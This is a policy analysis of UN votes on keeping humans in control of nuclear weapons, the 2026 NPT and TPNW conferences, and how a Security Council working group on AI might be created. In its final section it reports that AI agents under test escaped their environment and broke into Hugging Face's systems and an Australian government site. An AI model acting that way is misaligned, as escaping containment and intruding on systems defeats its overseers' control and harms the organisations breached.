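There was no separate vote on paragraph 1, which demands human control, so no government has voted against human control alone, only against a text that includes it. In *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, an editorial for a publication that follows the committee, Bjertén and Varella (2025) wrote that the votes of the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies signal "grave danger". The votes are weak evidence that any of these governments plans to automate a launch, because the governments could have objected to many other things in the text.

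The abstentions followed alliances more closely than views on AI. In the committee, all 29 NATO members without their own nuclear weapons abstained, making up two-thirds of all abstentions. The four European Union members outside NATO (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) voted in favour. However, Australia also voted in favour, even though it too relies on American nuclear weapons for its protection.

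Mexico's text appears less divisive when compared with the annual resolution in support of the TPNW, which the Assembly also adopted on 1 December, by 119 votes to 45 with 12 abstentions. The AI resolution had about as many supporters but a fifth as many opponents. Japan, for instance, voted against the treaty resolution in the committee and abstained on the AI one. Many governments that reject a ban on nuclear weapons were evidently unwilling to vote against a text on keeping humans in control of them.

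The Assembly doesn't count abstentions when it works out a majority, so the resolution passed with 93 per cent of the votes counted. None of the 118 states in favour has nuclear weapons, so that figure is a poor guide to the resolution's effect on them.

### Why France, Britain and the United States voted no

France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control in 2022, in words that the resolution quotes with approval. They voted against the resolution and explained why in a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which devotes three sentences to the subject. They said they could not support the text because it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then restated their 2022 commitment in nearly the same words.

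That repetition shows that the Trump administration still stood by the 2022 formula in October 2025, nine months after taking office. The formula goes further than anything Trump and Xi are reported to have agreed since.

The three governments' complaint about benefits is partly fair. The benefits mentioned in the preamble mostly concern disarmament. The sponsors could have added that AI might detect a faulty sensor or expose a false alarm, which would make a mistaken launch less likely. But the complaint doesn't explain a no vote, because other governments shared it and voted differently. Australia and Switzerland said the text should have done more to recognise what AI can offer, but voted for it. Japan, which raised the balance between risks and opportunities, abstained.

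France, Britain and the United States also voted against paragraph 4, on discussing the subject again the following year. That question has nothing to do with how well the text describes AI's benefits, so another possible explanation is that they were reluctant to let the Assembly deal with nuclear command systems at all. The vote doesn't prove this, because a government that opposes a resolution will naturally oppose its follow-up too.

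American statements from the same weeks fit that explanation. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on nuclear resolutions argued that the obstacle to disarmament is the refusal of China and Russia to engage in meaningful arms control, not "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". It also asked sponsors to present recurring nuclear resolutions every two or three years instead of annually. The United States said it would reject all efforts by the UN "to assert control over AI" when it explained its vote against resolution 80/58, the Assembly's other text on military AI that year. France and Britain co-sponsored resolution 80/58, so their difficulty was presumably with the nuclear subject rather than with military AI in general.

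A third possible reason is that a government can interpret its own promise as it likes. The 2022 paper never defined which actions are "critical", and nobody else has a right to ask. Resolution 80/23 covers the whole command system and calls for published policies that make the principle "operational", and other states could use each new debate to ask where those policies are. Four of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states opposed the resolution, which Mennesson and Harjani take as a sign that these states thought even a non-binding text would create expectations about their behaviour. That seems right to me, although a government also risks very little by voting no when it knows the text will pass.

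### The other nuclear-armed states

Russia announced the day before that it would vote no and urged others to do the same. Its delegate argued that separating the nuclear side of AI from the wider strategic balance was counterproductive, and that the discussion belonged mainly among states with nuclear weapons. He also called the resolution premature, arguing that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means and that any commitment would therefore be speculative and open to different readings.

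The point about definitions has some merit, since even the short promise of 2024 can be read in different ways. But paragraph 3 of the resolution asks states to develop common understandings, which is the work Russia says must come first. One advantage of leaving that work to the nuclear-armed states is that only they know how their systems operate. But they have not done it so far, and the rest of the world would have no say in a danger it shares.

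China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, according to Mennesson and Harjani, but it abstained. Voting no would have been awkward because the text cites China's own 2024 statement as an example to others. Paragraph 2 may have kept China from voting yes. Explaining China's vote on a different resolution that week, its delegate said that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and should allow for differences between countries' forces, policies and security. A government with a smaller arsenal gives away more when it describes how its command system works, because a smaller arsenal is easier to destroy in a first strike.

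Pakistan objected that the resolution dealt only with command systems and left out other nuclear risks from AI. It also thought the text overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they run these systems and what they disclose. The first objection is sound, because human control of launch decisions does not address AI-enabled cyberattacks or conventional strikes on nuclear forces. In the committee, Pakistan voted for the paragraph on technical weaknesses, and was the only nuclear-armed state to support either of the two paragraphs voted on separately there.

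North Korea abstained on both of those paragraphs and then voted against the draft as a whole. Neither North Korea nor Israel appears in Reaching Critical Will's list of delegations that explained their votes on the draft. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation would be hard to reconcile with the policy proposed in paragraph 2.

### What supporters thought of the text

Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition on disarmament in the search for agreement. Its delegate told the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected the text anyway. The concessions won no votes from nuclear-armed states, but they did win votes elsewhere. Switzerland's delegate said that improvements in the text's focus and balance during the consultations had contributed to his country's decision to vote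 yes.

Zimbabwe (2025) also voted yes, but "not as a license for any use or threat of use of nuclear weapons". It was responding to the worry that rules for handling nuclear weapons safely make it easier to keep them. Zimbabwe and Egypt disliked the word "possible" in the resolution's title because they consider the risks real. The word is defensible, since there is no public case of AI in a command system bringing a country close to a launch.

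Switzerland said the text did not address what is special about human control of nuclear weapons, or set out concretely how the follow-up should proceed. It abstained on the sixth paragraph of the preamble because malfunction, exploitation and intrusion are risks of digital systems in general, and because the wording might suggest that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

Switzerland is right that several people can normally catch an error before it leads to a launch, but the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed that an error can be dangerous without directly causing one. Switzerland's criticism of the phrase "human control" is more important, because the phrase has to cover both an officer who watches a radar screen for eight hours and a president who has eight minutes to decide, and they need very different safeguards.

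### What a majority can do on its own

Mennesson and Harjani value the resolution because it gives states a permanent place to discuss AI in nuclear command systems, where norms can develop gradually. The Observer Research Foundation is more sceptical. It calls the resolution a cautious step towards reducing risks, limited by rivalry between the major powers and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

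In another resolution from the same session, the Assembly voted by 170 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to set up a group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which is due to meet for the first time in 2027. Russia and the United States voted against it in the committee. Russia's delegate said that his country would not take part, that the group's findings would carry no authority for it, and that states would have to renegotiate any verification system from scratch for Russia to join. The experts may still do good technical work, but the Assembly can't make governments that have warheads use the results.

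The same limit applies to resolution 80/23. Its supporters could adopt definitions of human control, list unacceptable uses of AI and ask for annual reports, but a nuclear-armed state could ignore all of this without breaking any obligation. Any effect would have to be indirect, for instance if a legislator in Paris or London asked why the government had not published the policy that the Assembly requested. That could work where legislators can question the government about defence, but not in North Korea.

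Paragraph 4 allowed any state to propose a follow-up text at the 81st session in autumn 2026. Mennesson and Harjani wrote in January of that year and the Observer Research Foundation in April, so neither analysis covers what the committee then did with the item. In the 2025 votes, Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the resolution as a whole but voted to keep the subject on the agenda. Japan also said it wanted to continue the dialogue with Mexico. A follow-up text that gave more space to AI's benefits might win over some of these states, and perhaps other allies of the United States after them.

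More votes of this kind would make the nuclear-armed states look more isolated but would not bring them closer to accepting the rule. The rise from 115 votes in the committee to 118 in the Assembly did not move them. One vote from a nuclear-armed state would matter more than 20 from states without nuclear weapons, because it would be the first from a government with launch decisions to keep under human control. China and Pakistan seem most likely to cast such a vote. China has already accepted the principle in its own words, and Pakistan accepted part of the 2025 text.

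### The 2026 NPT Review Conference

The parties to the NPT met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states belong to the treaty, so a consensus document with a sentence on human control would have had their consent.

Human control had come up at an NPT conference once before, in the Western states' 2022 working paper. In 2026, negotiators considered wording on human control for the final document, which went through four drafts. They deleted the wording after Russia objected that it was unnecessary.

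About half a year earlier, Russia had argued in the First Committee that a commitment on human control was premature because nobody agreed on what the term meant. That does not fit well with the objection that the wording is unnecessary because nuclear-armed states already keep humans in control, which assumes the term is clear enough to describe what they do. Russia may have raised both objections because it does not want other countries to have any say in how it runs its command system. Perimeter could be another reason, since any agreed text on human control would lead to questions about it.

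The deletion also reflects how consensus works. Consensus usually favors the side that objects to a minor point, because a government can get a sentence removed just by saying that it can't accept the document with the sentence in it. To keep the sentence, another government would have to be willing to block the whole document, which covers everything the treaty deals with, and few would do that for a line on AI.

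The number of participants makes this worse. If each of the 191 parties had a 1 per cent chance of rejecting a particular sentence, and they decided independently, all of them would accept it only about 15 per cent of the time. The real odds are better, because allies tend to object to the same things and small delegations rarely hold out alone. But a final document contains many sentences, and the parties must accept all of them.

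The wording on human control was dropped, but the conference still ended without a final document, chiefly because the parties could not agree on wording about Iran. The failure is therefore not evidence of a broad disagreement about who should decide on a nuclear launch, and the outcome would almost certainly have been the same if the sentence on human control had stayed in.

The deletion is better evidence, but only of the objecting state's position. Under consensus, a government that dislikes a sentence can keep quiet and let another object, whereas in a vote it would have to take a position that others could count. The result therefore doesn't show whether Russia was alone or whether other nuclear-weapon states were relieved to see the sentence removed. Presumably France, Britain and the United States could have accepted a sentence in the words of their 2022 pledge, and China could have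 accepted one limited to the launch decision. It's possible that all four would have agreed to the narrower version.

### The first TPNW review conference

The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, adopted a declaration on 4 December 2026. WPXI, an American television station, reported that the conference urged those states to ensure human control of their weapons.

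Their absence had more to do with the treaty itself than with AI. In their joint statement of October 2025, France, Britain and the United States said that they did not regard the TPNW as an effective disarmament measure. They also rejected the idea that it contributes to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow in practice and regard as legally binding. India, Pakistan and Israel each told the First Committee that the treaty did not bind them. Pakistan and Israel also objected that it had been negotiated outside the bodies they consider responsible.

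A nuclear-armed state that attended might have seemed to accept the TPNW as a legitimate place to discuss its arsenal. That would be a much larger concession than agreeing that a human must decide on a launch. The TPNW is therefore a poor place to seek a promise of human control, even from a government that would make it elsewhere.

The parties to the treaty had an easy decision to make, since the declaration asked nothing of them on this point. It also added little to the number of states on record. The treaty had 75 parties by then, compared with the 118 states that voted for resolution 80/23, and many of the 75 had presumably voted for the resolution too. (The overlap is not complete. Fiji and Mongolia are parties to the treaty, and both abstained on the resolution in the committee.)

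The declaration is still useful to campaigners, because it shows that the strongest opponents of nuclear weapons don't regard human control as a distraction from abolishing them. These governments think that nobody should ever use a nuclear weapon, but they asked for human control anyway, presumably because abolition is a long way off and a mistaken launch could happen before then.

### What each decision rule produced

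| Place | How it decides | Nuclear-armed states taking part | Result on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, 2025 | Majority vote | All nine, with none in favour | A demand that covers all of NC3 and binds nobody |
| NPT Review Conference, May 2026 | Consensus | Five | Wording deleted, and no final document |
| TPNW review conference, December 2026 | Agreement among states that have renounced nuclear weapons | None | A declaration that urges human control |

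The General Assembly can adopt a strong resolution by majority vote, without the support of the nuclear-armed states that would have to follow it. Conferences that work by consensus include some of those states, but any one of them can have the text removed. The parties to the TPNW meet without the nuclear-armed states, so those states can't block a declaration, but, as with the Assembly's resolution, their agreement is still missing.

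Changing how either forum makes decisions would not have made human control an obligation, because that depends on whether the nuclear-armed states want it to be one. If the NPT conference had voted, the wording on human control would probably have passed, but Russia would have treated it as it treats resolution 80/23. If the General Assembly had required consensus, it would not have adopted the resolution. A forum can at most make it harder for the nuclear-armed states to avoid saying whether they want the obligation.

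The Assembly could go further than it did in 2025. The sponsors of a future resolution could ask for a separate vote on a sentence stating that only a human being may decide to use a nuclear weapon. France, Britain, the United States and China have all accepted this principle in their own statements. They could no longer object to the sentence by citing other parts of the text, such as its treatment of AI's benefits or its requests for published policies. Their support would give the Assembly its first text on the subject backed by nuclear-armed states, and if they voted no, they would have to explain what they had meant by their earlier promises.

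## How a Security Council working group on AI could be set up

The Security Council could create the working group that Yi Zeng suggested even if a permanent member objected, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Reaching agreement within the group would be harder.

### The votes needed

Article 29 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council create "such subsidiary organs as it deems necessary" for its work. Rule 28 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure lets it appoint a commission, a committee or a rapporteur (one person who studies a question and reports on it). The UN's official digest, the *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council*, reprints both texts. Neither text restricts the subject or size of a new body, so a resolution of a few lines would be enough.

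Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, a procedural decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and permanent members cannot veto it. The Charter doesn't list which decisions are procedural. In 1949 the General Assembly recommended a list that included the creation of subsidiary organs, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024). The list does not bind the Council, but Article 29, which allows the Council to create subsidiary organs, appears in the Charter under the heading "Procedure", which also suggests that creating them is a procedural decision.

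A government that wanted an AI group would circulate a draft and ask the Council's president for a meeting. If another member objected to the meeting, the Council would first vote on whether to adopt the agenda. This vote and the vote on the group would each need nine members in favour, and neither could be vetoed, so the ten elected members could in theory win both without any permanent member.

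Contested procedural votes are fairly common. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists 32 up to August 2025. Eighteen of the proposals passed, 13 of them over objections from China, Russia or both. Five received exactly nine votes, and a 2018 proposal to hear the UN human rights chief on Syria failed with eight. But most of these votes were about holding a meeting or inviting a speaker, and none was about creating a subsidiary organ. The five permanent members also never voted together against the elected members, so creating a working group that all five opposed would have no precedent in this period.

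### The Laos subcommittee and the double veto

In 1959, the Council created a subsidiary organ despite a permanent member's negative vote. The government of Laos, which was fighting communist-led forces, accused North Vietnam of helping them and asked the UN to send an emergency force. The United States, Britain and France proposed a subcommittee of four Council members: Argentina, Italy, Japan and Tunisia. Under the resolution, reprinted in the *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the subcommittee was to examine the statements made to the Council, receive further ones, conduct "such inquiries as it may determine necessary" and report back.

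The Soviet delegate, Arkady Sobolev, tried to stop it with what lawyers call a double veto. At the 1945 San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China had issued a statement on voting, which France later joined. Under the statement, if members disagreed about whether a matter was procedural, the Council should vote on that question first, and the permanent members would have a veto in that vote. A permanent member could therefore vote no twice, first to make the matter substantive and then to defeat it.

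Sobolev asked for the preliminary vote and lost it by 10 to 1. He argued that his vote was a veto, because a decision that the matter was procedural needed the agreement of every permanent member. The Council's president that month, Egidio Ortona of Italy, ruled that the Charter had already made the matter procedural by putting Article 29 under "Procedure". The Council then approved the subcommittee by 10 votes to 1. The Soviet Union called the resolution illegal and not binding.

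Both sides relied on the 1945 statement. In the official record of the UN Security Council's *848th Meeting* (1959), Sobolev quotes a passage saying that a decision to investigate can begin a "chain of events" that ends in enforcement, and therefore requires the permanent members to be unanimous. He thought the subcommittee would amount to an investigation because it could look into whether a state had committed aggression. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of the Council's voting, notes that his opponents cited a different passage, which says the Council sets up the bodies it needs by procedural vote. France added that the subcommittee would only collect information and would not prejudge any later decision.

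Sobolev also had a precedent from May 1948, when the Council considered a subcommittee on the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia. Eight of the Council's 11 members voted to treat the matter as procedural, but the French president ruled that it was one of substance because a permanent member had voted against. The vote in 1959 was similar, but the president ruled the opposite way. A president's ruling stands unless the Council overrules it, and in 1959 nobody asked for a vote on Ortona's. The presidency changes every month, so supporters of an AI group would do well to propose it when a sympathetic member is president.

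The subcommittee reported in November 1959, two months after its creation. *The Question of Laos and the Double Veto in the Security Council*, a 1960 legal comment, notes that the subcommittee was careful to call its work an "inquiry" and not an "investigation", meaning that it would receive facts from the Laotian government instead of seeking them on its own initiative. The subcommittee still visited the sites of the alleged attacks and heard 41 witnesses, 40 of whom said that the rebels were getting support from North Vietnamese territory. It could not clearly establish whether regular North Vietnamese troops had crossed the border.

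The Laos case is only a partial precedent for an AI group, because Laos wanted the subcommittee on its territory, while no nuclear-armed state is likely to invite one into its command posts. Whether Sobolev's argument applied would also depend more on the group's task than on its name. The argument would hardly apply if the Council asked the group to study AI and report, but an accused government could make it with some force if the group had to find out which government was behind a particular cyberattack. Any order requiring states to report AI incidents would be a substantive decision, which a permanent member could veto.

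### Why creating the group would be the easier part

The Laos subcommittee had four members, none of them a permanent member of the Council. The Council's committees today normally include all 15 members, meet in private and decide by consensus, according to the United Nations. If an AI working group followed the same rules, a permanent member that could not veto its creation could still block everything it wrote. Security Council Report's *Sanctions Committees* (2006) points out that all 15 members have a veto in the committees that oversee sanctions, including the ten that have none in the Council itself.

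A permanent member could also delay the group's start by not agreeing on a chair. The 15 members agree each year on who will chair the Council's subsidiary bodies, and recently this has taken months. By 31 March 2025, those bodies had been without chairs for 62 working days, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council, a website that updates Sievers and Daws's handbook. The members did not agree until 29 May, and on 1 June 2026 they had still not agreed on the 2026 chairs.

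When it creates the group, the Council could instead keep the membership small, as it did in 1959, or let the group adopt reports by nine votes. It could also ask the chair for a summary that lists each disagreement and who holds which view, which would not need any member's consent. The chair's summary is the most promising option, because a permanent member that stayed out of a small group or lost a vote in a large one would have no reason to carry out the result. From the summary, other governments could at least learn exactly what the members disagreed about.

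Council members could start an informal AI group without a formal decision. The chart *Security Council Subsidiary Bodies* (Security Council Report, 2023) lists informal expert groups on protecting civilians, on women, peace and security, and on climate change and security, and classifies them as "not official subsidiary bodies". One to three Council members chaired each group. A similar group on AI could hear researchers and compare national policies, but it couldn't speak for the Council.

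### Three existing models

Three kinds of body have very different strengths: an informal working group, such as the Working Group on Children and Armed Conflict; a committee under a binding resolution, such as the 1540 Committee; and a commission created by the General Assembly, such as the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

| | Working Group on Children and Armed Conflict | 1540 Committee | UN Atomic Energy Commission |
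|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Since 2005 | Since 2004 | 1946–1952 |
| Mandate | Review UN reports on abuses of children in wars | Follow how states keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors | Propose international control of atomic energy and the elimination of atomic weapons |
| Members | All 15 Council members | All 15 Council members | All 11 Council members, plus Canada when it was not on the Council |
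| Expert staff | None of its own; UN monitors supply the facts | A group of up to nine experts | Scientists in the national delegations |
| Powers | Recommendations | Collects reports and arranges help; no inspections or penalties | Recommendations to the Council |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus | Majority vote |

The children's group is closest to what Zeng described. The Council created it in July 2005, together with a system through which UN staff in war zones verify killings, recruitment of children, attacks on schools and other abuses. The group discusses the resulting country reports and adopts conclusions addressed to the warring parties and others. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2025) describes wide agreement that these conclusions, along with the Secretary-General's annual reports, promote accountability and help change how the parties behave. By December 2025, armed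 forces and groups had released more than 220,000 children since the UN began this work in the 1990s, and parties to conflicts had signed over 40 action plans. The group was only partly responsible for these results, because UN envoys and field staff did much of the work.

In 2025 the group adopted conclusions on only one country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). It began negotiating on Burkina Faso and Mali but did not finish, and reports on Myanmar, Syria and Somalia were waiting. Late agreement on chairs had left the group about seven months to work, and American opposition to language on gender seems to have prolonged some of the talks. If governments find it this hard to agree on protecting children even when they have verified facts, an AI group with no comparable source of facts would probably do no better.

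The Council may find it easier to agree on general subjects than on individual countries. The Procedure of the UN Security Council recounts that the Council unanimously took note "with interest" of a report by its informal working group on how to make sanctions more effective. That is encouraging for a group that would write about AI in general terms, although the sanctions group was created in 2000 and took until December 2006 to finish its report.

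The 1540 Committee monitors how states carry out resolution 1540 of 2004, which obliges every state to adopt laws and controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. By August 2025, 185 states had sent at least one report and eight had sent none, the committee's chair told the Council in a statement published by the United Nations. By March 2026, 157 states had named an official as a point of contact, according to Security Council Report (2026). More governments have taken part in this committee's work than in that of any other body considered here.

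Most of that participation is shallow. States had sent 539 reports by August 2025, an average of fewer than two updates for each first report, and only two states had sent additional information in the period the chair was covering. Thirty-nine states had submitted voluntary action plans by November 2025, according to the United Nations. The committee also depends on its experts, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reports that Council members asked for vacancies among them to be filled. The committee had no chair that March, so the United States briefed the Council on its behalf as holder of the presidency. The Council has, however, extended the committee's mandate to November 2032.

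A resolution modelled on resolution 1540 could do more about AI than a working group. AI companies are non-state actors too, so the Council could require governments to make them protect their most capable models from theft or report serious accidents. But the resolution would pass only if none of the five permanent members voted against it. They accepted resolution 1540 partly because it restrains terrorists and not their own arsenals. They would find it much harder to accept a rule on who may launch their own nuclear weapons.

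The UN Atomic Energy Commission dealt with that harder problem. The General Assembly created it in January 1946, in its first resolution, but told it to report to the Security Council and follow the Council's directions on matters of security. In June the United States proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect every country. Under the proposal, no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, at a time when only the United States had any. It also refused to give up the veto and saw the inspections as a threat to its sovereignty.

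The commission could vote, so it could adopt reports despite Soviet objections. In December 1946 it voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to adopt a report based largely on the American plan. The report went to the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By May 1948 the commission was reporting an impasse, and in June the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution that would have endorsed its work. The Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952.

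Majority voting in an AI group would probably move the deadlock to the Council in the same way. The underlying dispute could also return. In 1946 the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suspected that those controls would keep it behind. Governments that trail in AI could have the same suspicion about proposals to inspect advanced models.

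### The duty in Article 26

Article 26 of the Charter also makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for a "system for the regulation of armaments", so that the world devotes as few people and resources as possible to weapons. The Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' military chiefs or their representatives, is supposed to help. The Council would submit the plans to UN members, who would decide whether to accept them.

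The Council has never submitted such a plan. In 1947 it set up a Commission for Conventional Armaments, which had to leave atomic weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission and failed because of the same Cold War divisions. *Main subsidiary bodies of the Security Council, 1946 to present*, from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, lists the commission among its earliest entries. The Military Staff Committee still exists but has done almost nothing on armaments. Costa Rica held a Council debate on Article 26 in November 2008, which produced a statement but no plan.

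Article 26 would help supporters of an AI group because it answers the objection that the Council has no role in planning arms control in peacetime. Software that selects targets or guides missiles is plausibly part of an armament, and so is a nuclear command system. The article covers general-purpose AI less clearly, because the same model can write a school essay or plan a cyberattack. Article 26 also gives the Council no way around the veto, since adopting a plan would be a substantive decision. A working group set up under Article 29 could prepare a plan, but any permanent member could block the Council from sending it to anyone outside.

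### A mandate that fits Zeng's suggestion

A realistic mandate would last two years, with a report every six months, and would allow the chair to record disagreements. Its short-term subjects could be AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), cyberattacks by AI agents, and incident reporting. Its long-term subject could be loss of control over AI.

On NC3, the group could write a shared glossary and collect national statements. The most it could realistically produce is a single sentence on human final authority, but Russia could block that under a consensus rule, as it blocked similar wording at the NPT conference. India, Israel and North Korea could take part only as guests, because they have no permanent seat and none is an elected member in 2026. Talks would stall as soon as anyone asked how an actual NC3 system works.

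AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some can break into computer networks. An agent might run on rented servers in one country, use a model made by a company in a second, and work for a client in a third. The group could agree on which records each government should preserve after an attack, such as server logs, the model's version and the instructions it was given. It could also list targets that are off limits to all agents, starting with early-warning satellites and nuclear command networks. Several members have their own cyber forces and may want to keep the list short. The group would not decide who was responsible for an attack, because it would work by consensus and any member could block a finding against itself.

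The group could design a common form for reporting incidents and ask every government to name an official who can be reached at any hour. The 1540 Committee's 157 points of contact show that most states will name a contact. A short definition of a serious incident would also help, such as an AI system entering a network without authorisation or continuing after an operator tried to stop it. The United States and China already plan a channel for incidents, and the group could extend the idea to other countries. Setting the threshold for a report would be difficult, because the facts are often held by companies that fear lawsuits and by security services that would rather keep a newly discovered weakness secret. The 1540 figures suggest another problem, because states mostly send one report and few updates, while an incident system depends on updates as investigators learn more.

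Loss of control is the hardest subject because governments would have to prepare for something whose likelihood they dispute. The group could leave the scientific assessment to the UN's panel of AI scientists and concentrate on emergencies. Governments could work out who has the legal power to shut down a data centre, which other governments that person should call first, and how those governments would know that the call was genuine. They could do this without agreeing on how likely an emergency is. They would be much less willing to limit how capable an AI system may become, because such limits would fall mainly on the United States and China. Checking the limits would require access to computers and models, which would revive the dispute over inspection that helped to end the Atomic Energy Commission.

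### Do experts agree more easily?

Zeng argued for a working group mainly on the grounds that experts would reach consensus more easily than politicians. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the Atomic Energy Commission. In September 1946 its scientific and technical committee, which included Soviet and American scientists, unanimously reported that it saw no scientific reason to think effective control was technically impossible. The scientists did not say whether control was politically possible, and the delegations soon showed that it wasn't.

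In a second, similar case, experts from eight countries on both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to discuss how to detect nuclear tests. In less than eight weeks, they agreed on a network of 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land, plus about ten ships. Their agreement made treaty talks possible, but it covered only the facts known that summer. Governments then argued for years about on-site inspections, partly because new American data showed that underground explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought. The 1963 treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

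Both cases involved scientists, whereas the experts who negotiate conclusions in the children's group are mostly diplomats acting on instructions, and they failed to agree on Myanmar and Syria. Security Council Report recommends keeping the same experts in place for longer, which might help them work together but would not change their instructions. If an AI group consisted of such diplomats, Zeng's argument would hardly apply.

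Independent specialists are freer to agree, but governments can obstruct them. The Council uses such specialists on the panels that investigate sanctions violations. HLS PILAC's *Subsidiary Bodies of Sanctions Committees* (2024), a primer from a Harvard Law School programme, lists among the panels' problems undue interference by states and failure to act on the panels' recommendations. In March 2024 Russia ended the panel on North Korea by vetoing its renewal. A panel on AI would risk the same veto if its findings embarrassed a permanent member, unless the Council had given it no end date.

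Zeng's claim is therefore most convincing for factual questions that can be answered without exposing anyone's secrets. Specialists could probably agree on what a useful incident report contains or how a poisoned dataset can mislead an early-warning system. They would have more trouble agreeing about loss of control, and even independent scientists might not reach consensus. Physicists everywhere understood how a bomb worked in 1946, but AI researchers disagree about whether future systems would resist correction and what would prevent it.

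## Security Council debates on AI and the objections to a working group

The Security Council has held three further formal meetings on AI since Yi Zeng suggested a working group in July 2023. There is no sign that any Council member proposed or endorsed the group at these meetings, and none of the meetings led to a resolution on AI.

### The meetings since 2023

| Date | Organised by | Experts and company leaders who spoke |
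|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark, Yi Zeng |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Yoshua Bengio, Yejin Choi |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Clément Delangue |

AI has no agenda item of its own at the Security Council. The Council discussed it in 2023 and 2024 under the broad heading "Maintenance of international peace and security", and each of the four meetings on AI took place because the country holding the presidency chose the subject. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) calls the Korean meeting the signature event of Korea's presidency. The meetings were 17, 9 and 12 months apart, and nobody was responsible for following up suggestions between them. A working group could do that, which is arguably a better reason to create one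 than Zeng's claim that experts agree more easily than politicians.

Members have also held Arria-formula meetings, informal gatherings that any member can organise and that produce no decisions. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one in December 2023 on AI, hate speech and disinformation. Greece held another in April 2025 with France, South Korea and three countries outside the Council. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair opened it by asking speakers to be brief because the list was long and the meeting had to end at six. Such meetings let many governments speak but leave no time for drafting.

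The closest the Council has come to a formal result is a presidential statement of October 2024 on how scientific developments affect peace and security. Such statements need the agreement of all 15 members and are not binding. Four countries have also issued a joint statement on AI in the Council. *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, an analysis by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, says it opens the door to AI issues "without staking any governance claims".

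The Council discussed technology four times in eleven weeks in autumn 2026. On 11 September members discussed how terrorists use AI and drones, and were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports tense negotiations over the statement's references to new technology. The French meeting on AI followed on 23 September, and a debate on drones, autonomous vessels and shipping in October. On 24 November Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired a debate on technology and conflict resolution. WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026) lists early warning, mediation and peacekeeping among that debate's topics. The Council has shown interest in AI but has dealt with it piecemeal, under whatever heading each presidency preferred.

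### Human control of nuclear weapons in these debates

Secretary-General António Guterres has done more than any member state to keep the nuclear rule before the Council. At the September 2025 debate, he said that until nuclear weapons are eliminated, humans, not machines, must make any decision to use them. Mexico submitted the draft of resolution 80/23 to the General Assembly about three weeks later.

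Guterres returned to the subject in November 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called the possible integration of AI into nuclear command systems (NC3) a recipe for catastrophe and said that human beings alone must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The second remark calls for humans to have final authority. The first, taken literally, is a much broader warning against AI anywhere in NC3, including the missile-tracking software that American companies are already developing. Guterres did not explain how much AI in NC3 he would accept.

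News reports of the September 2026 meeting mention no proposal on nuclear launch decisions. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, came closest when he asked governments to be cautious with military AI, avoid strategic misjudgement and arms races, and ensure that humans always keep the final decision, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. This is close to Zeng's wording and logically covers nuclear weapons, but the report does not mention Fu naming them. At the November debate, India said that responsibility for lethal autonomous weapons must always rest with humans. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports no comment by India's ambassador on nuclear command.

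The rule's main advocate in the Council is therefore Secretary-General António Guterres, who has no vote there and whose term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor may not raise the rule as often.

### What the 2026 speakers asked for

France called the September 2026 meeting after accidents with AI agents that summer. In July, agents being tested by the AI company OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an analysis from New York University, calls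 the meeting the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control.

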